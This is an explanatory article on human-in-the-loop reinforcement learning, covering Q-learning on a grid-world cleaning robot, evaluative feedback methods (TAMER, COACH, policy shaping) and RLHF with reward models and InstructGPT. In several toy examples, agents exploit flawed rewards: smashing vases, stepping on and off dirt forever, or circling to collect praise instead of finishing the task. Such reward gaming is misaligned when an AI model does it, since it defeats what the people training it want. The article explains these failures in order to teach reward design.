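# Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning: How People Train Agents and What They Learn from Agents' Failures

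## The reinforcement learning loop and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what has just happened, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games, steer robots and recommend films. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people take part while the agent is still learning. They approve or disapprove of its actions, say which of two attempts they prefer, show it how to do the task, or stop it before it does damage. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), gives ChatGPT as a well-known example. Its developers trained a model to predict people's judgements of its answers, then trained the chatbot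 to produce answers that the model scored highly.

### A robot that cleans a room

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses a test task in which a simulated cleaning robot moves one cell at a time through a room of 8 by 8 cells. Two cells hold dirt, some hold vases and one is the exit. The robot gets +0.5 for each dirt patch (once per attempt), -1 for breaking a vase, +1 for reaching the exit and nothing for crossing bare floor. Reaching the exit ends the attempt, or episode, and the next one starts with the dirt back in place.

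A state is everything the robot's choice can depend on, which here is its position and which patches are already clean, so there are 64 × 4 = 256 states. An action is a move. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

The reward $r_t$ is the number that follows a single action. The return is the sum of all the rewards from that point on, with later ones counting for less:

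$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The robot's discount $\gamma$ is 0.95, so every extra step of delay takes 5% off a reward. If the robot cleans the two patches on its third and eighth moves and leaves on its fourteenth, its return from the start is $0.5 \times 0.95^2 + 0.5 \times 0.95^7 + 0.95^{13}$, or about 1.31. Breaking a vase on the sixth move would subtract $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, and leave 0.54.

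Value is the return to expect. It comes in two forms, one for a state and one for an action in a state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all the ways things can go when the robot follows policy $\pi$. The robot gets no reward for reaching the bare floor next to the exit, but that spot has a high value because the +1 reward is one move away.

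The robot has to discover these values. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and after each move it corrects one entry. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = \Bigl[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1}, b) \Bigr] - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The last term is the old estimate. The bracket holds a newer one, made a step later with one real reward in hand: that reward plus the discounted highest entry among the actions $b$ open to the robot in the next state. A positive error means that the move turned out better than the table predicted. The robot then shifts the old entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new estimate:

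$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Hilpert and colleagues used Q-learning with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. Q-learning updates each entry using the highest entry for the next state, regardless of which action the robot takes there.

Suppose every entry starts at zero. Both patches are clean, the robot stands one cell to the left of the exit, and it moves right. The reward is 1 and nothing follows, so the error is $1 + 0.95 \times 0 - 0 = 1$ and the entry rises from 0 to 0.1. In the next episode, again with both patches clean, the robot reaches that same cell from one cell further left. This move earns no reward, but it leads to a cell whose best entry is now 0.1. The error is $0 + 0.95 \times 0.1 - 0 = 0.095$, and the entry becomes 0.0095. The correct values for the two moves are 1 and 0.95, so the robot needs many more visits to learn them, and after two episodes the exit's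 reward has affected entries only up to two cells away. Someone watching the robot would notice very little of this learning. In the simulation, large errors appeared during the first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly rose.

If the robot always took the action with the highest entry, it might settle on the first dirt patch it found and never find the other. To explore, it picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, the action with the highest entry. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, even a robot with a perfect table will sometimes hit a vase because of a random action.

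### Why the written reward falls short

All of this takes the reward as given, but a person has to write it. This is notoriously difficult, as Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) note in *Assessing Policy Updates*, and small mistakes can produce unintended behaviour.

A small mistake in the reward can change what the robot learns. Suppose the designer forgets the -1 penalty for smashing a vase, and the exit is four moves away through a vase or six moves away by a detour. The straight route returns $0.95^3$, about 0.86, and the detour returns $0.95^5$, about 0.77, so a robot that learns well will smash the vase. With the penalty on the second move, the straight route returns about -0.09 and the detour is better. Or suppose the designer rewards the robot every time it crosses the patch of dirt, instead of once per episode. Stepping on and off the patch forever would return $0.5 / (1 - 0.95^2)$,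 about 5.1, so a robot that learns well would never leave.

Designers usually find such mistakes by trial and error. For many tasks, though, no one can write a reward at all. People recognise a courteous answer or a comfortable ride when they meet one, but they can't reduce it to a formula. Retzlaff and colleagues consider human input particularly advantageous in these cases. There are also two more practical reasons to involve people. Rewards may be so rare that an agent wanders for a very long time before it finds one, and a person can steer it there. A physical robot can also do real damage while it explores, such as breaking vases.

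### Seven points of entry

People can enter the loop at seven points:

- A designer writes the reward, and may rewrite it after seeing what the robot has learned to do.
- A trainer watches the robot's moves and signals approval or disapproval of each.
- A judge watches two runs through the room and says which was better.
- A demonstrator drives the robot through the room, and the robot learns from the recording.
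- A supervisor takes over the controls when the robot gets into trouble, and hands them back afterwards.
- An overseer vetoes a move towards a vase before the robot can make it.
- A user compares the robot's updated policy with its old one and decides which to keep.

These jobs require different skills and amounts of attention. Demonstrators have to know how to do the task, whereas a trainer who only approves or disapproves just has to recognise good behaviour. *CueLearner* (2025) argues for relative feedback, a middle option in which the trainer picks from a few simple choices to indicate how an action should change. In takeovers, the person acts only when the learner reaches a problematic or unfamiliar state, as *OHP-RL* (2026) describes for robot arms, but has to watch the rest of the time. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, calls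 this a "human bottleneck" because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train a robot this way. Liu proposes a system that tries to keep the benefit of corrections without needing the person.

Deciding on an update looks like the lightest of the seven jobs, and it may be among the hardest to do well. Solomon and colleagues write it out formally. Let $R^H$ be the reward function that reflects what the user actually wants. The worth of a policy to that user is then

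$$V^{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^{H}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

and the user should accept the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ only if $V^H(\pi_{t+1}) > V^H(\pi_t)$. Outside an experiment nobody can compute either side. $R^H$ is not written down anywhere, and the user sees a handful of runs out of all the possible ones. Nor is it safe to assume that feedback helped. A badly specified reward, conflicting preferences or too little data can leave the policy no better, or worse, and people tend to expect improvement by default.

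### What counts as being in the loop

Some meanings of "human in the loop" have little to do with learning. In work on control systems, the phrase describes how a machine runs. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a human-in-the-loop system takes no action without a person's approval, which suits slow decisions such as planning a trajectory. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts independently while a person monitors its status and offers guidance. Either arrangement can work with a fixed policy. If an operator stops a cleaning robot with a fixed policy before it hits a vase, the robot will still approach the next vase in the same way.

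When a robot trains on a fixed set of old recordings, its policy has no influence on what those recordings contain. If it develops a bad habit in a corner that no demonstrator visited, no one is there to correct it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods behind ChatGPT, closes the loop only if people go on to judge what the newly trained agent produces. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a form of RLHF in which developers first fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts people's judgements, to comparisons they have already collected, and then train the agent against it. The paper's alternative is to collect preferences as the agent acts, by showing an expert where it is heading and letting the expert step in.

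Training counts as human-in-the-loop when people's actions change the policy and the policy's behavior shapes what people respond to next. Much supervision after release also qualifies. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, reviews systems in which people correct failures during deployment and the corrections are used for further training. The operator at the vase is in the training loop only if the stop changes the policy.

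Retzlaff and colleagues argue for a much wider definition. They consider reinforcement learning fundamentally a human-in-the-loop paradigm, even when the agent ends up working alone, and describe four phases in which people take part. During development, specialists define the problem and choose the states, actions and reward. During learning, experts give feedback and advice or rule out certain actions. During evaluation, experts decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training or needs a different problem definition. After deployment, developers decide whether it should keep learning, and customers decide where to use it. Teams can return to an earlier phase if an agent performs poorly.

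This wide definition is hard to fault as a description. Someone chose the 256 states, the -1 and the 0.95, and those choices still shape what a robot learns when it trains overnight in an empty building. The definition also keeps the designer in view, which helps because the designer is sometimes the one who made the mistake. But if all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, the term no longer distinguishes a robot whose reward someone wrote once from a robot that someone corrects at every turn, and it becomes awkward to ask whether the corrections helped. Broad usage can also hide who is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop, since the human runs the system and the AI only assists.

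The survey also gives a narrower definition, in which people provide input while the agent is learning. This more useful definition treats writing the reward once before training as design, but counts rewriting it after watching the robot smash a vase as part of the loop.

### Failure and fault

A person who watches an agent break a vase sees the breakage but not its cause. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), a study of people reviewing an agent that plays a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, adapts two terms from software engineering to separate the two. A failure is a decision that the user can see and that falls short of the user's own standards. A fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it. The paper compares a failure to a symptom and a fault to the disease. The engineering definition it builds on is wider and counts any underlying cause or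 condition that may lead to a failure as a fault. The wider definition is necessary for learning agents, because an agent can reason flawlessly from a badly written reward and still fail.

A broken vase could have several causes. The designer may have left vases out of the reward, in which case the robot's table is accurate and more practice will make it break vases more reliably. Or the reward may be fine, but the robot has rarely been in that part of the room, so its entry for the move is still close to zero and it needs more practice. The move may also have been one of the robot's random ones, with nothing wrong in the table or the reward. The failure looks the same in each case, and someone who guesses the wrong cause will apply the wrong remedy.

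A fault can also exist without causing a failure. A robot with no penalty for breaking vases may still go round one because a dirt patch happens to lie on that side. Its behaviour looks careful until somebody moves the dirt. Whether something counts as a failure also depends on the observer's standards. A person who only wants the robot out of the room quickly might count the trip to the dirt as a failure, while its owner sees the robot doing its job.

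In this loop, the agent learns from the rewards, judgements, demonstrations and corrections that people supply. People may also learn from the agent, especially from its failures. They may learn how it makes decisions, how the task works, or what was wrong with their instructions.

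## Approving or disapproving of single actions

The easiest way for a person to help a learning robot is to press one of two buttons, "good" or "bad", after a move. Researchers call this evaluative feedback. The program records each press as +1 or -1, but how it should use the number depends on what the person meant. The press might be a reward that the robot should collect as often as it can, like the +1 at the exit. It might also be a judgment of the move, a sign of whether the robot is doing better than usual, or evidence about which move is correct. Each reading leads to a different learning rule, and the same presses can train a robot to leave the room under one rule and to walk in circles under another.

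### Approval as ordinary reward

A button press that signals approval or disapproval can serve as the reward $r_t$ in Q-learning without any change to the algorithm. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) traces this approach to work from 2001 and notes that later researchers found it more efficient to treat a person's criticism as information about the policy.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the trainer wants the cleaning robot to keep off a rug on its way out. Four cells form a square, with the rug in the bottom right corner and the exit just beyond the top right one. The robot starts on the rug. It steps left onto the floor (good), moves up (good), moves right towards the exit (good), and then steps down onto the rug again (bad). Every one of those presses is sensible. With the discount $\gamma$ at 0.95, one lap is worth

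$$L = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 - 0.95^3 \approx 1.995$$

The next lap brings the same presses four steps later, so it is worth $0.95^4$ as much, and so on for ever:

$$G = L\,(1 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \dots) = \frac{L}{1-\gamma^4} \approx \frac{1.995}{0.1855} \approx 10.8$$

The exit gives a reward of 1, once. Circling gives a return of about 9.2, even when the robot starts right next to the exit, where the circle begins with the -1. A robot that maximises its return will therefore never leave, although its trainer did nothing unusual.

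The trainer could break this loop by punishing the step onto the rug more than about 2.5 times as hard as they praise the other steps, or by staying silent until the robot leaves. A bonus can't create loops if it equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is a score assigned to state $s$. Over a whole run, the intermediate scores cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every route from the starting state $s_0$. But Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that human feedback may not take this form, because it can be infrequent and at times inconsistent.

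### How people use praise and punishment

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give approval in patterns that form loops. Participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path from the bottom left corner of a nine-tile board to a house at the top right, without entering a garden that covered four tiles.

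In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers also asked which sequences of feedback, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, a dog would prefer to no feedback. They used these answers to count a loop through the garden only if the participant's own judgments implied a net gain for the dog. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one such loop. A six-step walk along the path and back through the garden earned +1.20 on average, on a scale where treats were worth 1.

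Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn a net reward by pacing back and forth.

Withdrawing praise once a dog knows the task would stop the loops from earning a net reward, but people do this slowly. When 37 people trained a single dog that the researchers had scripted to improve, the six-step loop still earned +0.67 on the eighth day. Another 41 people saw the dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. Their total for the loop fell to 0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero, though they still praised the correct intermediate steps.

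The last three studies, with 180 people each, used real learning algorithms. Some treated feedback as reward to maximise, while others used it to infer which policy the trainer had in mind. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the inferring kind into the house. The reward maximisers tended to keep collecting praise on the path and never go in. Simulations showed that these same learners could master the task under a fixed scheme that gave praise only for reaching the house and punishment for mistakes. Participants never found that scheme, and they gave no less praise for intermediate steps to learners that were exploiting that praise. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy did not change the main result.

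These sessions were short, at ten days of ten steps or fewer, and participants were told only that the dog would learn from their feedback. With more practice, or an explanation of how the learner worked, people might adapt. Still, the habit seems to extend beyond virtual dogs. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment to work as well when it sends a message at no cost to the offender as when it imposes a cost.

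### TAMER: approval as a verdict to predict

If a person's approval judges only the robot's current action, the robot has no reason to add up approval over time. Knox and Stone (2009) based TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on this idea in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects. Someone who presses "bad" as the robot turns towards a vase is thinking of the crash two moves later, so the robot does not have to work backwards from the crash.

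A TAMER agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the press $h$ for action $a$ in state $s$. In its simplest form, with one table entry for each pair, the rule is

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[h - \hat H(s,a)\bigr], \qquad a = \arg\max_b \hat H(s,b)$$

The bracket has no discount or next state, unlike the Q-learning error. Next to the exit, the prediction for leaving approaches +1 and the one for stepping onto the rug approaches -1, so the robot leaves. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the situation instead of a table, so one press can also shift the predictions for similar situations.

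The robot makes no random moves. If it keeps making a move the trainer dislikes, the prediction for that move falls until another move ranks higher, and the robot tries that one. This works as long as the trainer knows which moves are good. When the trainer doesn't press a button, the robot changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped because they were satisfied with the result.

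Fast tasks raise a problem of timing, because the press arrives after the agent has moved on. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions, using a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the share

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, each action lasted about 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's press was equally likely to follow an action by any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The action before it falls partly within that range and gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program compares the press with the weighted sum of its predictions for these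 actions, then divides the correction among them in the same proportions.

Nine people each did two practice runs and then trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. These agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games to get there and had learned nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

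In Mountain Car, the agents that 19 people trained beat a well-tuned conventional learner for about five episodes before it caught up. The agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the conventional learner. Approval and disapproval helped agents improve quickly at first, but the trainer's judgement then limited how good they became.

### COACH: approval relative to what the agent usually does

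Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same move earns less praise. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing some green cells. The dog behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

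People rated the dog's first step in that third episode on a scale from -50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had watched a bad dog, -18.3 among those who had watched an alright dog, and -10.8 among those who had watched a good one. A fixed function $H(s,a)$ cannot reproduce these differences, because the state and the action were the same each time.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the value of what the agent usually does:

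$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach the exit by smashing through a vase (worth -0.09), by a long route of ten moves (0.63) or by a short detour of six (0.77). At first it takes the vase route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, so its average value is about -0.01. The long route then has an advantage of 0.64 and deserves strong praise. Once the robot takes the short detour 90% of the time, its average rises to 0.72 and the long route's advantage drops to -0.09. The short detour's advantage also falls, from 0.78 to 0.05, so it deserves less praise than before. On this account, trainers may give less feedback as the agent improves because its good actions are now only slightly better than its average, not because they are tired or bored.

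The study supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. A dog's usual move has an advantage of zero, yet people scolded the alright dog for repeating it. They may have been comparing the move with the behavior they wanted as well as with the dog's usual behavior.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, adjusts the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy and $f$ for the feedback, the update is

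$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and disapproval moves it in the opposite direction. For example, a program might compute the probabilities of three moves from one preference number per move, with all three equally likely at first. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, a single +1 raises the chosen move's preference by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each, which raises the chosen move's probability from 33% to 40%. If the feedback equals the advantage, these steps on average follow the gradient of expected return to a policy that no small change can improve. To give exact advantages, the trainer would need to know the agent's policy, which in practice they have to estimate by watching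 the agent.

For delays, COACH attributes each press to the action taken $d$ steps earlier and passes some of the credit further back through an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent gradients:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 for ordinary presses, so the credit halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. For a special +4 press they set $\lambda$ to 0.9999, so the credit took almost four minutes to halve and one press could reinforce a whole sequence of moves.

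Using COACH, the trainer taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball, then the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it +4 on arrival, which taught it to go to the cylinder by itself. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined steps, and it tended to forget what it had learned. It could also respond to praise by doing the opposite. If a burst of quick presses has taught TAMER to predict +5 for staying still, and it predicts +3 for driving forward, a single +1 for staying still lowers the first prediction, perhaps to less than +3. The robot then drives off just after its trainer has praised it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this reversal in a test they designed for the purpose. In COACH,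 any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

The robot trial was more a demonstration than a comparison, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who used teaching strategies that suited COACH. The word "convergent" in COACH's name also needs qualifying. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three kinds of feedback they examined, including advantages. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges for all three.

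### Policy shaping: approval as evidence

TAMER and COACH take a press at face value, but people sometimes hit the wrong button. Griffith and colleagues treated each "right" or "wrong" as a piece of evidence about whether the move was the correct one. Let $C$ be the probability that a label agrees with the correct policy. If the move starts at even odds, each "right" multiplies the odds that it is correct by $C/(1-C)$ and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. Only the difference $\Delta$ between the two counts matters:

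$$P(\text{move is correct}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If a trainer's labels are correct 80% of the time ($C = 0.8$), the probability that a move is right is 80% after one "right" label, 94% after two, and 50% after one "right" and one "wrong". If $C = 0.5$, the labels are no better than chance and don't change the probability.

The agent also learns from ordinary rewards, and it multiplies the probabilities from those rewards by the probabilities from the trainer's labels. Suppose the robot's own experience gives 70% for left and 30% for up, and the trainer has approved of going up once. If only one move can be correct, that label gives 20% for left and 80% for up. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the robot goes up 63% of the time. If the trainer was mistaken, the robot can later correct for it with enough experience of its own.

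Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant no improvement over learning without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for adding the labels to the reward. When the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). They gave the algorithm the value of $C$, which nobody knows for a real trainer, and did not test reaction delays.

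A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values. That is a fair description of how the feedback is recorded, but each count applies to a single action and the counts are never added up along a route, so they give the agent no incentive to go in circles.

### From small grids to harder tasks

All three methods were first used on small problems, or on robots with hand-built descriptions of their visual input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to the video game Minecraft. The best delay setting there was a single step of just over a second, compared with 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot, so developers have to tune the delay for each task and trainer.

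The bigger obstacle is the amount of feedback needed. "Bad" rules out one action and leaves the robot to guess among the rest, which helps little when it can head in any direction. Relative feedback, such as "more to the left", leaves much less to guess. An older method, also named COACH but separate from MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, learns from corrections of this kind. The person still has to supply the direction of every correction. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes how the method sets the size, using a second model that predicts the person's feedback.

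*CueLearner* trains a neural network to supply the direction too. For an action $a$ that could be better, the ideal answer from the trainer is the direction in which value rises fastest:

$$h = \frac{\partial Q/\partial a}{\lVert \partial Q/\partial a \rVert}$$

The trainer only has to choose a label, which for a walking robot is "clockwise", "counterclockwise" or "already fine". From these labels the network $\phi$ learns to predict a small correction, and the program applies it repeatedly, $a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$, until the action stops changing or the program reaches a step limit. During training, the program guides the agent in every second episode and lets it explore alone in the others.

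In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut training time by about a third, while it took five times as many good/bad labels to do the same. For a four-legged robot that had to find its way to a goal, 350 to 500 relative labels were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good/bad labels. The robot needed only 50 to 100 demonstrations, but demonstrations had no advantage in billiards.

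A program supplied the labels in those comparisons. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, trained a policy in simulation, and ran it on a real robot, which crossed obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. At that pace, ten times as many labels would take more than six hours. The approach works best for small adjustments. After the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a very different building, feedback did not improve success, and larger corrections lowered it from 68% to 61%.

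Another way to save effort is to ask for help less often. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask only when its progress had stalled or reversed, with a limited budget of questions and a pause after each one. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time, compared with 61% of the time without help. It used 13.2% of its budget, about half of what it used when it asked at every step.

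Asking at random moments worked just as well, though, with 12.6% of the budget and the same perfect success rate. The researchers think this is because the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. So the experiment shows that an arm can learn this task with fewer questions, but gives no evidence that the timing of the questions mattered. Their "human" was a program that answered with corrective actions instead of approval. The rule also relies on a measure of progress, such as the distance to the cube. Trainers are often needed because nobody can write down such a measure, and without one the robot can't use the rule to decide when to ask.

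## Comparing behaviours and learning a reward model

A trainer who presses "good" or "bad" has to watch the agent as it practises. Some agents need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch. In RLHF, a reward model scores the practice instead, so people only have to judge enough behaviour to train that model. They usually compare two attempts and pick the better one.

### From comparisons to a reward

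Training runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program saves clips of what it did.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward.
5. The new policy produces new clips, and people compare those.

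Step 3 needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each move a reward $\hat r(s,a)$, and these add up to a total $\hat R(\sigma)$ for a clip $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)]}}$$

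Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose one clip shows the cleaning robot cleaning both patches and then leaving. Without discounting, its total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. In the other clip, the robot leaves at once, for a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that a person prefers the first clip. The remaining 27% is the chance that they choose the second, since people make mistakes and some comparisons are close.

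The reward model doesn't start with these numbers. It has to learn them from the choices, by reducing the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \bigl[\, \mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2 and 0.5 for a tie. With the predicted 0.73, a vote for the cleaner run adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for the quick exit adds 1.31. The surprising vote therefore pulls harder on the scores. If nine people in ten prefer the cleaner run, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 9$, about 2.2. Nobody tells the program which moves earned a clip its votes. But if clips in which the robot crosses dirt keep winning, a higher score for that move lowers the loss.

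Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between clips, so if two clips have the same number of moves, adding 1 to the reward for every move changes none of the predictions. It can still ruin the policy, because a robot that earns 1 for any move gets its highest return by never leaving the room. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They suggest it may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

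### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the loop could work on much harder tasks than small grids. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The program trained three reward models on different samples of the judgements and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, though in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to the other never goes above 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

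On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved on most of the games, but the one that learned Q*bert from human judgements never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human judgements did better than the same type of learner trained on the game's own score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, but people rewarded the agent for getting closer.

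The method also worked for tasks with no predefined reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

These tests were small, and each result with human judges comes from a single run. The researchers themselves judged the backflips and two of the eight robotics tasks. In most of the other tests, a program replaced the human judges and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated robots trained on 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is probably because the reward model also gave credit to moves that usually come before a reward, so that credit didn't have to spread backwards step by step.

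The robots learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when the same program supplied the exact total reward of each clip as its score. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### Adapting the method to language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state, a whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after that answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early adaptation of reward learning to language models. People chose the best of four answers rather than the better of two, which made better use of the time they had spent reading the prompt.

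OpenAI's InstructGPT followed, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3, an earlier language model, learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons from one reading of the prompt, but they overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled comparisons from different prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept all the comparisons from each prompt together during training.

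In the last step, the language model trained to raise this quantity, averaged over its answers:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer must score at least 0.23 more to offset the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on people's judgements of certain kinds of answer, and its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

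Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Its scores on some standard language tests fell, but mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of that loss.

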